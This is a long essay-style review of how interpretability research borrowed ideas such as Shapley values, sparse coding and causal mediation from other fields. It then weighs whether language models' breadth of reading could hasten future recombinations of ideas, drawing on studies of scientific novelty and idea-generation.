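A language model's output can vary from run to run, and *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that whether Shapley's guarantees still hold depends on the implementation. Suppose the toy's output for x alone is 1 in one run and 1.2 in another. If we use 1 to compute x's credit and 1.2 to compute m's, the Shapley values are 1.5 and 2.4, which add up to 3.9 instead of 4. Storing one output for each coalition and reusing it restores the sum, but another set of runs would give different credits.

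Computation time is still the main obstacle, and researchers often reduce it by computing Shapley values for something simpler than the language model. *TokenShapley* (2025) traces the tokens of an answer to tokens in the context, using a nearest-neighbour model that predicts from the most similar stored examples. This makes the computation time manageable, but the credits describe the language model only as far as the two models agree. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) applies SHAP to a classifier that uses statistics of the attention heads to predict whether an answer is correct. The heads with the highest entropy, a measure of how widely they spread their attention, carried the most predictive signal. This finding is about the classifier and doesn't show that those heads produce the correct answers.

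The choice of payoff matters as much as the choice of players. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) ranks attention heads in three language models for removal, using a payoff based on the entropy of where the heads attend. A head that always attends to the same position has zero entropy, so its own term in the score is zero, even if the model's answer depends heavily on it. The score includes only single heads and pairs, which limits the computation but leaves out any effect that requires three or more heads.

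*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) includes a game that uses attention weights as payoffs. Each token contributes its own weight regardless of the order in which tokens are added, so the Shapley values are the attention weights, rescaled. This division satisfies all four axioms, but attention weights alone may not track what affects the output. The axioms ensure a consistent division of whatever total the researcher chooses, which can be a poor explanation if that total has little to do with the question.

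Intervening inside the model ties the payoff to the model's behaviour. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) uses Keinan's earlier method of disabling many combinations of components, and measures the effect on the whole output. It applies the method to Mixtral-8×7B, a language model that sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, and finds experts that specialise in particular languages.

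*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares ways of finding the attention heads and neuron layers behind a behaviour, scoring each by how much of the model's performance the selected parts recover. On addition problems, integrated gradients scored 1.20, while multiplying each value by a single slope, which needs less computation, scored 0.14. On one test of subject-verb agreement, the extra computation made little difference, with integrated gradients scoring 1.25 and the single-slope method 1.21. Methods that learn which components to keep by directly optimising the recovered performance did better than integrated gradients on some tasks, including a set of science questions, although they are not based on axioms about fair division.

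## How long the borrowings took and what held them up

In 1953 Shapley published his rule for dividing a total, and by 2025 researchers were using it to trace a language model's answers back to tokens in its context. Researchers applied causal abstraction to neural networks four years after the theory appeared. The table gives the year each idea appeared in its source field, the year researchers used it to study a neural network, and the year they used it on language models or the word vectors that came before them. "By" means an earlier use may exist.

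| Idea | Source field | Neural networks | Models of language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1953 | 2004 | By 2025 |
| Finding the stimulus that most excites a cell | 1959 | By 2009 | By 2021 |
| Distributed codes | 1986 | 1986 | By 2016 |
| Global workspace | 1988 | 2026 | 2026 |
| Mediation analysis | 1992 | 2020 | 2020 |
| Sparse coding | 1996 | 2015 | 2015 on word vectors, 2021 on BERT, widely from 2023 |
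| Decoding with a classifier (a parallel, not a borrowing) | 2001 | 2015 | By 2016 |
| Representational similarity | 2008 | By 2019 | By 2020 |
| Mixed selectivity | 2013 | Not borrowed | Not borrowed |
| Causal abstraction | 2017 | 2021 | 2021 |

Lesion experiments and syntax trees have no single founding paper, so they have no row in the table. Some of the other dates depend on which earlier work one counts as the source. Mediation analysis took 28 years counting from Robins and Greenland, but 19 counting from Pearl's 2001 definitions, which Vig and colleagues used.

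The source dates span 64 years, yet six of the nine ideas that reached neural networks did so between 2015 and 2026. The main obstacle was probably a lack of networks worth explaining. If it had been that nobody had read the source papers, the ideas would be unlikely to have arrived so close together.

### Sparse coding from 1996 to 2023

A borrowing can stall at any of four steps. Someone has to notice the link between the fields, adapt the method to a network, have a good enough model and enough computing power, and check that the results hold up. Sparse coding has the best-documented history, so its 27 years are the easiest to divide among these steps.

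For most of that time there was little to use dictionary learning on. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, interest in word vectors exploded after word2vec, a method for learning them, appeared in 2013. Faruqui and colleagues applied dictionary learning to word vectors in 2015. BERT appeared in 2018, a dictionary for its activations followed in 2021, and the sparse autoencoders that made the method popular appeared in 2023. Roughly 20 of the 27 years (1996 to 2013 and 2015 to 2018) were therefore spent waiting for models. The other seven are the gaps that followed word2vec, BERT and the 2021 dictionary.

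A dictionary from 2021 is evidence against the view that models alone caused the delay. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) fitted one dictionary to the outputs of all 12 of BERT's layers. The team included Bruno Olshausen, who had developed sparse coding on photographs 25 years earlier, and Yann LeCun of Facebook. They built on work that had split the word vector for "apple" into 0.16 of "fruit", 0.22 of "mobile & IT" and smaller or vaguer parts. They assumed that a word's activation inside BERT would split in the same way, and they allowed only non-negative strengths for the parts.

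One of their dictionary items picks out "left" in the sense of leaving. In the input layer, it responds equally to "he left his family" and "the left hand". By layer 4, its strength alone nearly separates the verb from the other uses. A simple classifier that read only this number scored 96.5 on a combined measure of precision and recall, against 96.3 for a copy of BERT retrained to label parts of speech. This is one word chosen as an illustration, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the dictionary. Other items responded to a run of adjectives, or to a measurement followed by its conversion in brackets, such as inches then centimetres. The method found unit conversions without being told to look for them, which the team considered its advantage over probes.

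The paper was easy to find. The AI news site Synced (2021) covered it within weeks, and the team built a website where anyone could browse the dictionary. Its subtitle described activations as a "linear superposition" about eighteen months before *Toy Models of Superposition* made "superposition" the standard term. At least one outsider, credwood, followed it up. In *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability*, an undated blog post written when Anthropic had published only toy-model results, credwood called the paper the most promising work so far and adapted its code to other transformers.

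Researchers had noticed the link by 2021, so the two years after that need another explanation. Part of it is that the method still had to be adapted. Yun and colleagues solved a separate optimisation for each activation, whereas an autoencoder needs only a single pass. They also presented dictionary learning as a way of visualising a model. They noted that BERT's individual positions "are not semantically meaningful" but did not explain why. The superposition hypothesis offered an explanation, and so a reason to expect that a dictionary would find what could not be seen in single neurons. Another possible cause is that most of the people who later took up the method did not follow the language-research workshops where this paper appeared.

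### What held up the others

Mediation analysis was delayed mainly by a lack of suitable models. GPT-2 came out in 2019, and Vig and colleagues applied Pearl's definitions to it a year later. The translation was easy because researchers can run the experiment those definitions call for on a network, though not on patients. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit two groups, Vig's and Geiger's, with the first use of activation patching on neural networks, both in 2020. Since both groups arrived at the method in the same year, a shortage of well-read people was probably not holding it back.

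Global workspace theory also could not be borrowed until there was a system to test. The theory was famous and its leading proponents were available to advise, so wider reading would not have helped an interpretability researcher in 2010. The wait was shorter for representational similarity, and the networks that Kornblith and colleagues compared in 2019 had existed for some years.

The Shapley value is the clearest example of a slow borrowing. By 2010, sampling had made it practical to compute for small classifiers. But applying it requires deciding what happens when an input is "absent", and in 2019 Sundararajan and Najmi were still listing versions that gave conflicting results. For large language models, computing power is also still an obstacle.

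Validation came last every time, after the method had already spread.

| Method | Early use | Prominent check on it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | 2022 | 2023, on whether tracing shows where to edit | 1 year |
| Sparse autoencoders on language models | 2023 | 2025, against simple baselines | 2 years |
| Probing | 2016 | 2019, with random labels as a control | 3 years |
| SHAP | 2017 | 2022, on predicting a model's response to changes | 5 years |

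These checks required little new theory from other fields. The 2025 tests compared autoencoders with linear probes and prompting, which every team that trained an autoencoder already had. One commenter on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* was not surprised that the dictionaries failed and asked why it had taken so long for anyone to point it out.

### Sharkey's case for inheritance

Lee Sharkey based that June 2025 post on a talk he had given at Google DeepMind. He blames the delay partly on what researchers read. Many people call mechanistic interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", a term from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn for a field that has not yet agreed on its concepts, methods and standards. Sharkey argues that it has had all three from the start, because it inherited them from computational neuroscience and connectionism.

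The concepts he lists are that networks represent things, that many neurons can share a representation, that representations can add together linearly, and that abstract ones build on simple ones. The methods include searching for the strongest stimulus, intervening on parts of the system, reducing the dimensions of the data, and sparse coding. The standards are also similar, in that showing that a neuron takes part in an interesting representation counts as a result in both fields. Examples are the "Jennifer Aniston" cell and the Donald Trump neuron that Goh and colleagues found in CLIP.

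Sharkey then argues that the field's first crisis arose because interpretability researchers had borrowed only part of the relevant neuroscience. They took the work on cells with one clear meaning and left out the work that complicated it. From about 2012 to 2021, researchers documented what neurons in image networks respond to. Nguyen and colleagues came across polysemantic neurons, which have no single meaning, in 2016, and from 2018 Chris Olah, a founder of the field, stressed how much trouble they caused. Such neurons can't serve as the units of an explanation. Neuroscientists already knew the phenomenon as mixed selectivity, with observations going back perhaps to 1998. In Sharkey's account, the crisis eased only after 2022, with the toy models and then dictionary learning, which was already a standard method in neuroscience.

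He calls his own post "vague and handwavy" and admits that one could equally see interpretability as a branch of machine learning, in which case it might well be pre-paradigmatic.

The timeline partly supports him. Four years passed between Olah's warnings and the toy models, and a neuroscientist could have told the field in 2018 to expect neurons with mixed meanings. But mixed selectivity explains why mixing is useful and gives no method for separating the meanings. Sparse coding was the borrowed idea that mattered. Language researchers had been using it on word vectors since 2015, so an interpretability researcher in 2018 would have found help sooner in their work than in recordings from monkeys.

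### Would the methods have arrived anyway?

A reader with a background in neuroscience replied in the comments that several of Sharkey's parallels, including the interventions, would fit almost any science. The reader thought interpretability researchers would undoubtedly have come up with ablation without computational neuroscience, though they might have used dimension reduction for visualisation a little less. The older concepts are also hard to assign to one field, because researchers moved freely between psychology, neuroscience and AI in the decades when those concepts took shape. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, worked for a time in a psychology department.

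The objection is convincing for the interventions but less so for sparse coding, which comes with a particular cost function and an assumption about the data that nobody would reach just by tinkering. The same reader also conceded that neuroscientists kept thinking about distributed and superposed codes while computer scientists had mostly put them aside. That makes the ideas a kind of inheritance from neuroscience, even if they never belonged only to that field.

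Sharkey also mentions work that interpretability researchers may have overlooked because it looked too much like neuroscience. In 2013 Sussillo and Barak analysed trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence by applying the same weights at every step. They looked for states in which the network settles, and used them to explain how it computes. Adam Shai, another commenter, offered a simpler explanation for the neglect. The analysis only makes sense for a system that feeds its state back into itself, and it probably can't be applied to the image networks that most people were studying. Sharkey agreed that this was fair but pointed out that a recurrent network is quite deep if one counts its time steps as layers. If Shai is right, the people who ignored the paper lost little, because its method didn't fit the networks they were studying.

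### Two communities that did not read each other

Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a gap between two much more closely related fields. Language researchers were analysing linguistic structure inside neural networks by 2016, and their workshop on the subject, BlackboxNLP, quickly became one of the most popular at the main computational linguistics conferences. Mechanistic interpretability began separately, in computer vision. Olah introduced the term in 2020 to distinguish his work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's answer. Vision dominated machine learning at the time. At one leading conference that year, more than three times as many papers cited the main vision conference as cited any of the conferences on language.

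In 2021 the mechanistic researchers turned to language models, which a community with similar aims was already studying. Many newcomers came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning, because they were worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Until the middle of 2023 they mostly shared results on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all, for fear of speeding up dangerous capabilities. A rule restricting preprints discouraged others from submitting to the language conferences. The language researchers often did not know that the forums existed.

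The split shows in who got credit. In his 2022 guide to the field, Neel Nanda attributed activation patching to Meng and colleagues' 2022 work on locating facts, though Vig's and Geiger's groups had used it two years earlier. Reading lists in popular tutorials started with work from 2021 or 2022. When Zou and colleagues introduced representation engineering in 2023, Yonatan Belinkov, a language researcher, welcomed the work but complained that it did not engage with about five years of research on the same topics.

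Database searches would have missed much of the work on mechanistic interpretability. *Unboxing the Black Box* reports that a Web of Science search for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" returned 23 publications for 2024, compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning". The index does not include forum posts, and many researchers whose work would qualify did not use the label.

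A harsher criticism, made within the AI safety community in 2023, was that its interpretability researchers had renamed existing ideas. Machine learning researchers had written about "entangled" representations, in which single neurons mix several underlying factors, since at least 2012. In 2016, Arora and colleagues called words with several meanings "polysemous", described their vectors as being in "superposition", and used sparse coding to separate the meanings. The early mechanistic papers on polysemantic neurons barely discussed the entanglement literature, although *Toy Models of Superposition* later covered it more thoroughly. On this view, the new vocabulary kept younger researchers from learning about useful methods.

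Defenders replied that groups often use different names for the same idea, and that a new framing can be productive. They also pointed out that nobody had produced an older paper on entanglement with the same arguments and experiments as the newer work on superposition. That last reply is the strongest, because *Toy Models of Superposition* did work out when features share dimensions, and its vocabulary helped explain the result. The criticism is more justified for the years before 2022, when the overlap with Arora's work was closest.

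A missing citation also doesn't always mean that researchers hadn't read the earlier work. In 2022, Chan and colleagues published causal scrubbing, a way of testing hypotheses about a network's mechanism, in a forum post that did not mention Geiger's work on causal abstraction. A reader later suggested that causal scrubbing was another rediscovery. The reply was that the team had known Geiger's work well, thought its own method was importantly different, and had forgotten to cite it.

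### Borrowings that left no trace

The table of dates lists only borrowings that someone completed and wrote up, except for mixed selectivity and the parallel from brain decoding. Researchers who spend three months trying to apply an idea from ecology or thermodynamics to a network and get nowhere seldom publish the result, so nobody knows how many attempts were made for each success. If 100 three-month attempts had produced eight lasting borrowings, they would have taken 25 years of one researcher's time, or about three years per success. Wider reading would supply more ideas to try, but someone would still have to test them, and the table doesn't indicate how many would fail.

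The selection also distorts the delays, because the table includes only ideas that have already been borrowed. It leaves out an idea from 1990 that nobody has borrowed in 36 years, and it can include an idea from 2017 only if borrowing it took nine years or less. The true delays are therefore probably longer than the recorded ones, especially for recent ideas, and some of the longest may be for useful ideas that interpretability researchers still have not noticed.

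Researchers also disagree about whether the successful borrowings were really successes. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that the field has failed to provide insight into AI behaviour despite years of effort, and trace the failure to a flawed basic assumption. Others accept the project but doubt its most celebrated borrowing, sparse autoencoders. Researchers converged on this method in the ten months between *Scaling Monosemanticity* in May 2024 and Google DeepMind's negative results in March 2025, before anyone had shown that it beat simpler methods on a useful task. Early critics of this convergence point out that negative evaluations had little effect until prominent supporters of the method reported their own.

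If the doubters are right about autoencoders, starting in 2021 instead of 2023 would not have produced an advance two years sooner. An earlier start might still have been worthwhile, because researchers could have made the disappointing comparisons of 2025 two years sooner and would have found the method's narrower use in exploration earlier. Hendrycks and Hiscott's verdict on the whole field is harder to reconcile with the swap that turned "Austin" into "Sacramento", which gave a specific and testable insight into one answer.

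### Where wider reading would have saved time

Of these borrowings, dictionary learning could have been sped up the most. Arora and colleagues had already applied it to word vectors when BERT was released in 2018, but Yun and colleagues did not apply it to BERT's activations until 2021. A researcher who knew the earlier work and cared about polysemantic neurons could have begun in 2019, four years before the method was widely adopted. Developing the autoencoder and finding the computing power to train it would have taken some of that time, so two years is a safer estimate of the time saved.

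Reading earlier work on activation patching would have saved up to two years, and only for the mechanistic community, since language researchers already had the method. For probes, reading would have prevented mistakes more than it sped up discoveries, since Hewitt and Liang had published their control in 2019.

Reading the source literature earlier would have done little to speed up the borrowing of the Shapley value, the global workspace or causal abstraction. The first was held up by a lack of computing power and the second by a lack of suitable models, while the third was hardly delayed. Whether reading would have helped with mixed selectivity is debatable, and Sharkey's estimate of the time lost is lower than his post implies. He told Shai that more familiarity with neuroscience might have saved the field some time, but not a huge amount, and that interpretability has since largely overtaken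 computational neuroscience as a source of relevant ideas.

In all three cases where reading would have helped, the missed papers were one to five years old, and language researchers had written them about neural networks. The table also shows delays of several decades between distant disciplines, but better reading could not have shortened most of these by much.

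## The argument that recombination favours widely read models

Wider reading would have sped up only a few of the past borrowings, but it could matter more from now on, because language models have read far more than any researcher. The case for expecting this has five premises:

1. The main advances in interpretability joined ideas that already existed.
2. The next advances will do the same.
3. Earlier advances came late because few people knew both of the literatures involved.
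4. Language models know both, and can pick out the combinations that will work.
5. It is possible to test such ideas without a slow human step.

If all five are true, the next advances should come early, before AI systems can do the whole of research unaided.

Sharkey's case for inheritance commits him to the first premise, but he holds the third only weakly. Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, defend something close to the second for science in general, calling the combining of existing elements "the preferred model from which to anticipate advance". If Sharkey is right that interpretability now supplies most of its own relevant ideas, the next combinations may come from inside the field, where wide reading gives less of an advantage.

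The fourth premise underlies a question from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which the economist Tyler Cowen discussed in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025). Patel asked why systems that had memorised nearly all human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He thought even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a cure. Cowen had joked in 2023 that the models had made such connections and nobody had asked for them, but by February 2025 he found this less clear. In *AI Daydreaming*, the essayist Gwern responds by imagining expensive models that "daydream" connections between distant subjects, to use as training data for cheaper models. On that view, the models of the time had read enough but lacked a process for looking for connections.

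The differences between brains and networks that Mineault and colleagues listed support the fifth premise. An experiment on a network needs no patients or animals, though someone still has to decide whether the result is meaningful.

### Methods, analogies and mergers

"Recombination" covers several kinds of work, some harder than others. Vig and colleagues borrowed a method, applying Pearl's definitions of direct and indirect effects to GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues started from an analogy. They matched parts of a language model to parts of a theory about the brain, then checked whether the relations between the parts also matched.

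Merging two theories means building a formalism that contains both. *Sparking Scientific Creativity via LLM-Driven Interdisciplinary Inspiration* (Kargupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. It combined behavioural psychology's account of reward, the mathematics of control theory, and research on how animals learn from secondary signals. A smaller example from interpretability is SHAP, which unified six existing methods under Shapley's rule. Someone can suggest a merger from reading alone, but somebody then has to do the mathematics.

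The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden classified creativity by what happens to the space of possible ideas. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity searches a space whose rules stay fixed, and transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can think things they could not before. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) uses this scheme to sort methods for getting research ideas out of language models. It places most of them at the combinational or exploratory level, based on how the methods work and not on a measure of how creative the results were.

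Mediation analysis on GPT-2 is a clear combinational case, since the method and the model had both been published and the new work was choosing sentences and a measure of bias. The JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders are exploratory, because each varies one part of an established design. The superposition hypothesis is harder to classify. It combined old ideas (distributed codes, compressed sensing and small networks), and the toy experiments explored how a feature's rarity and importance affect its storage. It also changed the unit of explanation from the neuron to the direction in activation space, which transformed the subject for people who were cataloguing neurons but was not new to connectionists.

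How an idea is classified therefore depends on whose framework one starts from. This matters because wide reading helps most with combining existing ideas. If the valuable part of superposition was the change of unit, a widely read model could have supplied the component ideas and still missed superposition.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

The best-known discovery made by reading is Don Swanson's. In 1986 Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, which restricts blood flow to the extremities. According to *EpiphaNet*, he found a few reports that these patients had unusually viscous blood and unusually stiff red cells. He then searched for papers on those properties whose titles did not mention Raynaud's, and learned that dietary fish oil lowers blood viscosity and makes red cells more flexible.

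The link has the form A–B–C. One literature connects the disease to the blood properties, another connects the blood properties to fish oil, and nobody had connected the disease to fish oil. Swanson called such literatures "complementary but disjoint". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* describes other links he found, including one between magnesium and migraine.

Three years later DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989), in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, reported a trial that randomly assigned 32 patients to fish oil or an olive-oil placebo. Neither the patients nor the researchers knew who got which. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, counts the trial as confirming Swanson's hypothesis.

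Swanson's discovery is strong evidence that a useful combination can go unnoticed because nobody reads both literatures, as premise 3 requires. It also shows that a reader with no training in the subject can find one. It is less encouraging about testing, since the answer had to wait for a trial in patients and then had little influence. When Wren searched in 2004 for papers on both Raynaud's and fish oil, he found five. Three were about text mining and one was the trial. The fifth reported that fish oil made no significant difference to Raynaud's symptoms in patients with a different underlying illness.

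### Unusual pairs in 17.9 million papers

One success is little evidence of how often science works this way. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, looked for a general pattern in 17.9 million papers. For every pair of works in a paper's reference list, they compared how often the two journals appeared together that year with how often they would have if the citations had been shuffled at random. They counted a journal pair as unusual if it appeared less often than expected by chance.

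Each paper got two scores. The score for the median pair measured how conventional most of its references were, and the score for the pair at the 10th percentile measured whether it included some unusual ones. A "hit" was a paper in the top 5% by citations over eight years.

| Bulk of the references | Share of hits with an unusual streak | Share of hits without one |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional than the median paper | 9.11% | 5.82% |
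| Less conventional than the median paper | 5.33% | 2.05% |

The best category held only 6.7% of papers, and only about 9% of those were hits, against an average of 5%. Its success supports premise 2, at least if citations are a fair sign of importance, because the highest-impact work tends to bring in something from outside. Papers with unusual pairs on a less conventional base (the bottom row) did barely better than average, which suggests that breadth alone is not enough. A model would have to know one field's ordinary practice very well before a distant idea was of much use to it.

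Unusual combinations of earlier work appeared in 49.7% of papers by teams of three or more authors and 36.1% of papers by single authors, which fits the idea that one person rarely knows enough to make these connections alone.

### Outsiders

Shi and Evans used 19.9 million biomedical papers, 541,000 physics papers and 6.5 million patents. They trained a model to predict which keywords, and which cited journals, papers would combine the following year. They rated a combination as more surprising the less probable it was under the model. In biomedicine, papers with the most surprising mix of cited journals were four times as likely as a random paper to be in the top 10% by citations. Papers that also had the most surprising mix of keywords were about five times as likely.

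They then asked who wrote the surprising papers. The strongest predictor of a hit was what they call an expedition, in which scientists publish in a field far from their usual ones. The most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits. Authors with unusually varied careers and teams with unusually mixed backgrounds also did better, but the effect was weaker. Expeditions made no significant difference for patents, where inventors routinely cross between fields.

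This looks like good evidence for premise 3, but the fit is imperfect. Someone who knows both literatures is more like the scientist with the varied career than the traveller from far away. The traveller may contribute something besides knowledge, such as different standards or a habit of asking questions that insiders have given up on. A language model trained on both fields might have absorbed the insiders' habits along with their results.

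The figures also cover only published papers. Suppose 1,000 teams try to work in a distant field, 100 of them publish a paper from it, and 35 of those papers become hits. Suppose another 1,000 teams stay in their own field, 500 publish, and the usual 10% of those papers, or 50, become hits. Published papers from expeditions would then be 3.5 times as likely to be hits, even though the teams that attempted expeditions produced fewer hits. Shi and Evans say they would like to test their measure on rejected papers, and they call for experiments on whether expeditions cause advances.

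Other evidence on whether crossing fields increases impact is mixed. Kargupta and colleagues cite findings that each additional discipline raises a paper's citations by about 20%. *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* reports that earlier findings conflicted, and mentions a study in which Dutch physics programmes that published more outside physics had less impact.

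### The burden of knowledge

*The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones, 2008) offers an economic explanation for why so few people would know two literatures. People have to learn a subject before they can advance it, so as knowledge accumulates, each generation must either study for longer or learn a narrower part of the subject. Those who specialise more narrowly need collaborators.

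Jones tested this on US patents. Between 1975 and 1999 the average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. He matched about 55,000 inventors to their dates of birth and found that the age at first invention was rising by 0.66 years per decade. Lone inventors also became less likely to change fields between patents, which he reads as specialisation growing by about 6% per decade. Teams were larger and inventors more specialised in fields where each patent rested on a longer chain of earlier ones. The data cover patents, not papers, and the inventors whose ages he could find were not a random sample.

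He illustrates the consequence with the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor joined him, but they did not know how to turn their design into a working chip. Federico Faggin did, and by one account he was probably the only person in the world who could have done it.

The burden of knowledge is the best theoretical support for premise 3. Models might escape the trade-off between breadth and depth that Jones describes, because a model learns many fields in a single training run and every copy then has them all. The theory fits interpretability less well than it fits chips, though, because the papers that interpretability researchers missed came from a neighbouring community and would not have taken a decade to master.

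### Recombination in hindsight

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, warned in 2025 that without a change in AI research, data centres would produce "yes-men on servers" rather than a new Einstein. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *AI Isn't Creating New Knowledge, Hugging Face Co-Founder Says* (2025) replied that most human inventions also combine existing techniques.

The reply is probably true, but it proves less than it seems to. Almost anything is a combination of existing parts if the parts are small enough, since every paper combines existing words. Natural selection can be described as a combination of selective breeding and the observation that many animals die before they reproduce, but nobody could describe it that way until Darwin and Wallace had supplied the idea. If premise 1 would be true of any advance, it gives no reason to expect the next one soon.

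The same example is awkward for premise 3. Farmers had bred animals for thousands of years and had watched many of them die young, so an enormous number of people knew both facts. Millions had also seen on a map that South America and Africa would fit together. All these people had the facts, and more reading would not have given them whatever they lacked.

Fixing the list of parts before looking at the advances is one way to give premise 2 some content. *Benefits and detriments of interdisciplinarity on early career scientists’ performance* distinguishes novelty, meaning recombining existing topics, from originality, meaning the first appearance of a new concept, theory or method. With the list fixed, an advance that needs a new concept counts against the premise.

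Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, came close to running this test on research about language models. They had a language model break papers into short statements of method, then grouped recurring statements into "idea atoms". Papers from before 2025 gave 191 atoms, which can form 1,143,135 triples. They trained a small model on the same papers to score how plausible each triple was, then checked its ranking against papers from 2025. The top 10,000 triples, less than 1% of the total, included 762 of the 2,424 that appeared in the 2025 papers. A random selection of 10,000 triples would have included about 21.

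So a good deal of new research does consist of foreseeable combinations. But most of the triples that the model recovered had already occurred together in earlier papers. Of the 1,411 triples that had not, the model's top 10,000 suggestions included 29, or 40 when Artiles and colleagues also favoured triples that no existing group of authors seemed likely to propose. The higher figure is one new combination for every 250 suggestions, counting any that somebody published. The test also couldn't detect new concepts, because it described the 2025 papers using only a fixed list of existing atoms, so it doesn't show what share of the important work needed an idea that was not on the list.

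### Too many pairs

A reader who knows everything has too many possible connections to choose from, which is the opposite of a specialist's problem. Wren had a program read 12.9 million records from a medical database and connect any two terms that appeared in the same title or abstract. He ranked the terms by how many intermediate terms linked them to Raynaud's disease, and fish oil came 1,025th. A second measure, which gave more weight to specific connections, ranked it 1,512th.

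This is because common terms connect nearly everything. "Blood" alone appears in 17.5% of the records, so almost any disease is two steps from almost any substance. Wren concluded that finding indirect links is easy and the hard part is choosing among them. Doctors already knew about the links to some of the terms above fish oil. But even if they knew about half of them, someone who spent a week on each of the rest would have needed about ten years to reach fish oil.

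Uzzi and colleagues used journals as their unit, and these form more than 122 million possible pairs. Artiles and colleagues estimate that AI research as a whole would yield about 30,000 atoms, which can form some 4.5 trillion triples. At the speed they report for a smaller set, scoring every triple would take one machine nearly 40 years, or a thousand machines two weeks. That is feasible, but trying them all out would be much harder.

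Suppose interpretability could borrow 10,000 ideas from other fields, and 10 of them would work. A fairly good judge might accept 90% of the good ideas and only 10% of the bad ones. It would then approve 9 that work and 999 that don't, so fewer than one in a hundred of its approvals would be right. A researcher who spent three months checking each approved idea would need about 250 years. If a machine could check each in a day and run a hundred checks at once, it would need less than two weeks.

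This makes premises 4 and 5 partial substitutes. A model can succeed with mediocre judgement if testing is quick and reliable, but it needs superb judgement if testing is slow. Reliability is the weak point, because when nearly all the candidates are bad, even a test with a small error rate lets through many bad ones. The accuracy and sparsity scores for autoencoders were a quick test of this kind.

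### Judgement about which pair matters

If testing does not become that easy, the argument depends on models being able to tell promising combinations from merely possible ones. This may be one of the last research skills that anyone automates. Models would have to learn it from the published record, which leaves out failed attempts and private reading, as Artiles and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers also take a long time to find out how well an idea works, as they did with probing and SHAP.

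Predictors trained on past research also favour what is already popular. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* includes only concepts that occur at least nine times in the literature, and acknowledges that such methods can miss promising concepts that are just emerging. Shi and Evans's model could tell real combinations of keywords from random ones more than 95% of the time, but the papers with the largest impact were the ones it had rated least likely.

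Some of this judgement seems learnable. When Artiles and colleagues gave moderate weight to unfamiliarity, their method ranked the combination used in *Judge Decoding*, a well-received 2025 paper on generating text faster, first out of 1.14 million. However, they chose that example afterwards, and the combination ranked 1,489th when unfamiliarity had no weight.

The conclusion may hold even if the models lack good judgement. An early advance can be one made with human help, so people could choose which ideas to pursue. Swanson did so himself. According to Wren, Swanson's software required the user to suggest both ends of the link, and it then searched for what lay between them. In an equivalent arrangement today, a model would propose borrowings and researchers would choose among them. If an expert can assess ten proposals a day, ten experts could assess 10,000 in a hundred working days.

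Experts who can judge the model's proposals are hard to find. A person has to understand both interpretability and, say, population ecology to recognise a good proposal that joins them, and by premise 3 hardly anyone does. The model could explain the ecology, but the person would then be relying on the model's account of why the two subjects fit together.

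## What language models do with their broad reading

Premise 4 requires a language model to know both literatures, notice a link between them, and pick out the link that matters from thousands that don't. These are separate abilities. For example, farmers before Darwin knew the facts behind natural selection but did not notice the link.

Researchers have mostly studied noticing and choosing by asking models for research ideas. The request implies that there is something to find, so these studies can't show whether a model would volunteer a connection while doing something else. They do show what kinds of connections models look for and how well they choose among them.

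### Ideas from the same papers

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared the ideas that people and language models developed from the same earlier papers. They took 11,683 published papers, about half from three machine learning conferences and half from the journal Nature Communications. For each one, a language model extracted the central idea and identified four to eight earlier papers that had most directly shaped it. Nine models then each proposed one new idea based only on the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers.

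GPT-5.4-mini sorted every idea into one of seven motivations (the gap it addresses, such as a missing explanation or a shortage of evidence) and one of seven methods (such as a formal derivation or a new measurement). The models proposed connecting and combining far more often than people did.

| Share of ideas | Human | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated by a need to connect separate literatures, methods or evidence | 12.1% | 47.1% to 64.2% |
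| Using synthesis or unification as the method | 5.1% | 22.5% to 38.7% |
| Motivated by a need to connect, machine learning papers only | 14.0% | 58.7% to 82.3% |
| Motivated by a need to connect, Nature Communications papers only | 10.2% | 24.3% to 54.2% |

The researchers also had a model summarize each idea in one sentence, then compared the main verbs in the human ideas with those in the ideas from two of the models. The verb was "integrate" in 34.2% of the model ideas and 2.35% of the human ones. It was "replace" in 0.92% of the model ideas and 9.13% of the human ones. A typical model idea joins two methods, while a typical human paper changes one part of an existing method.

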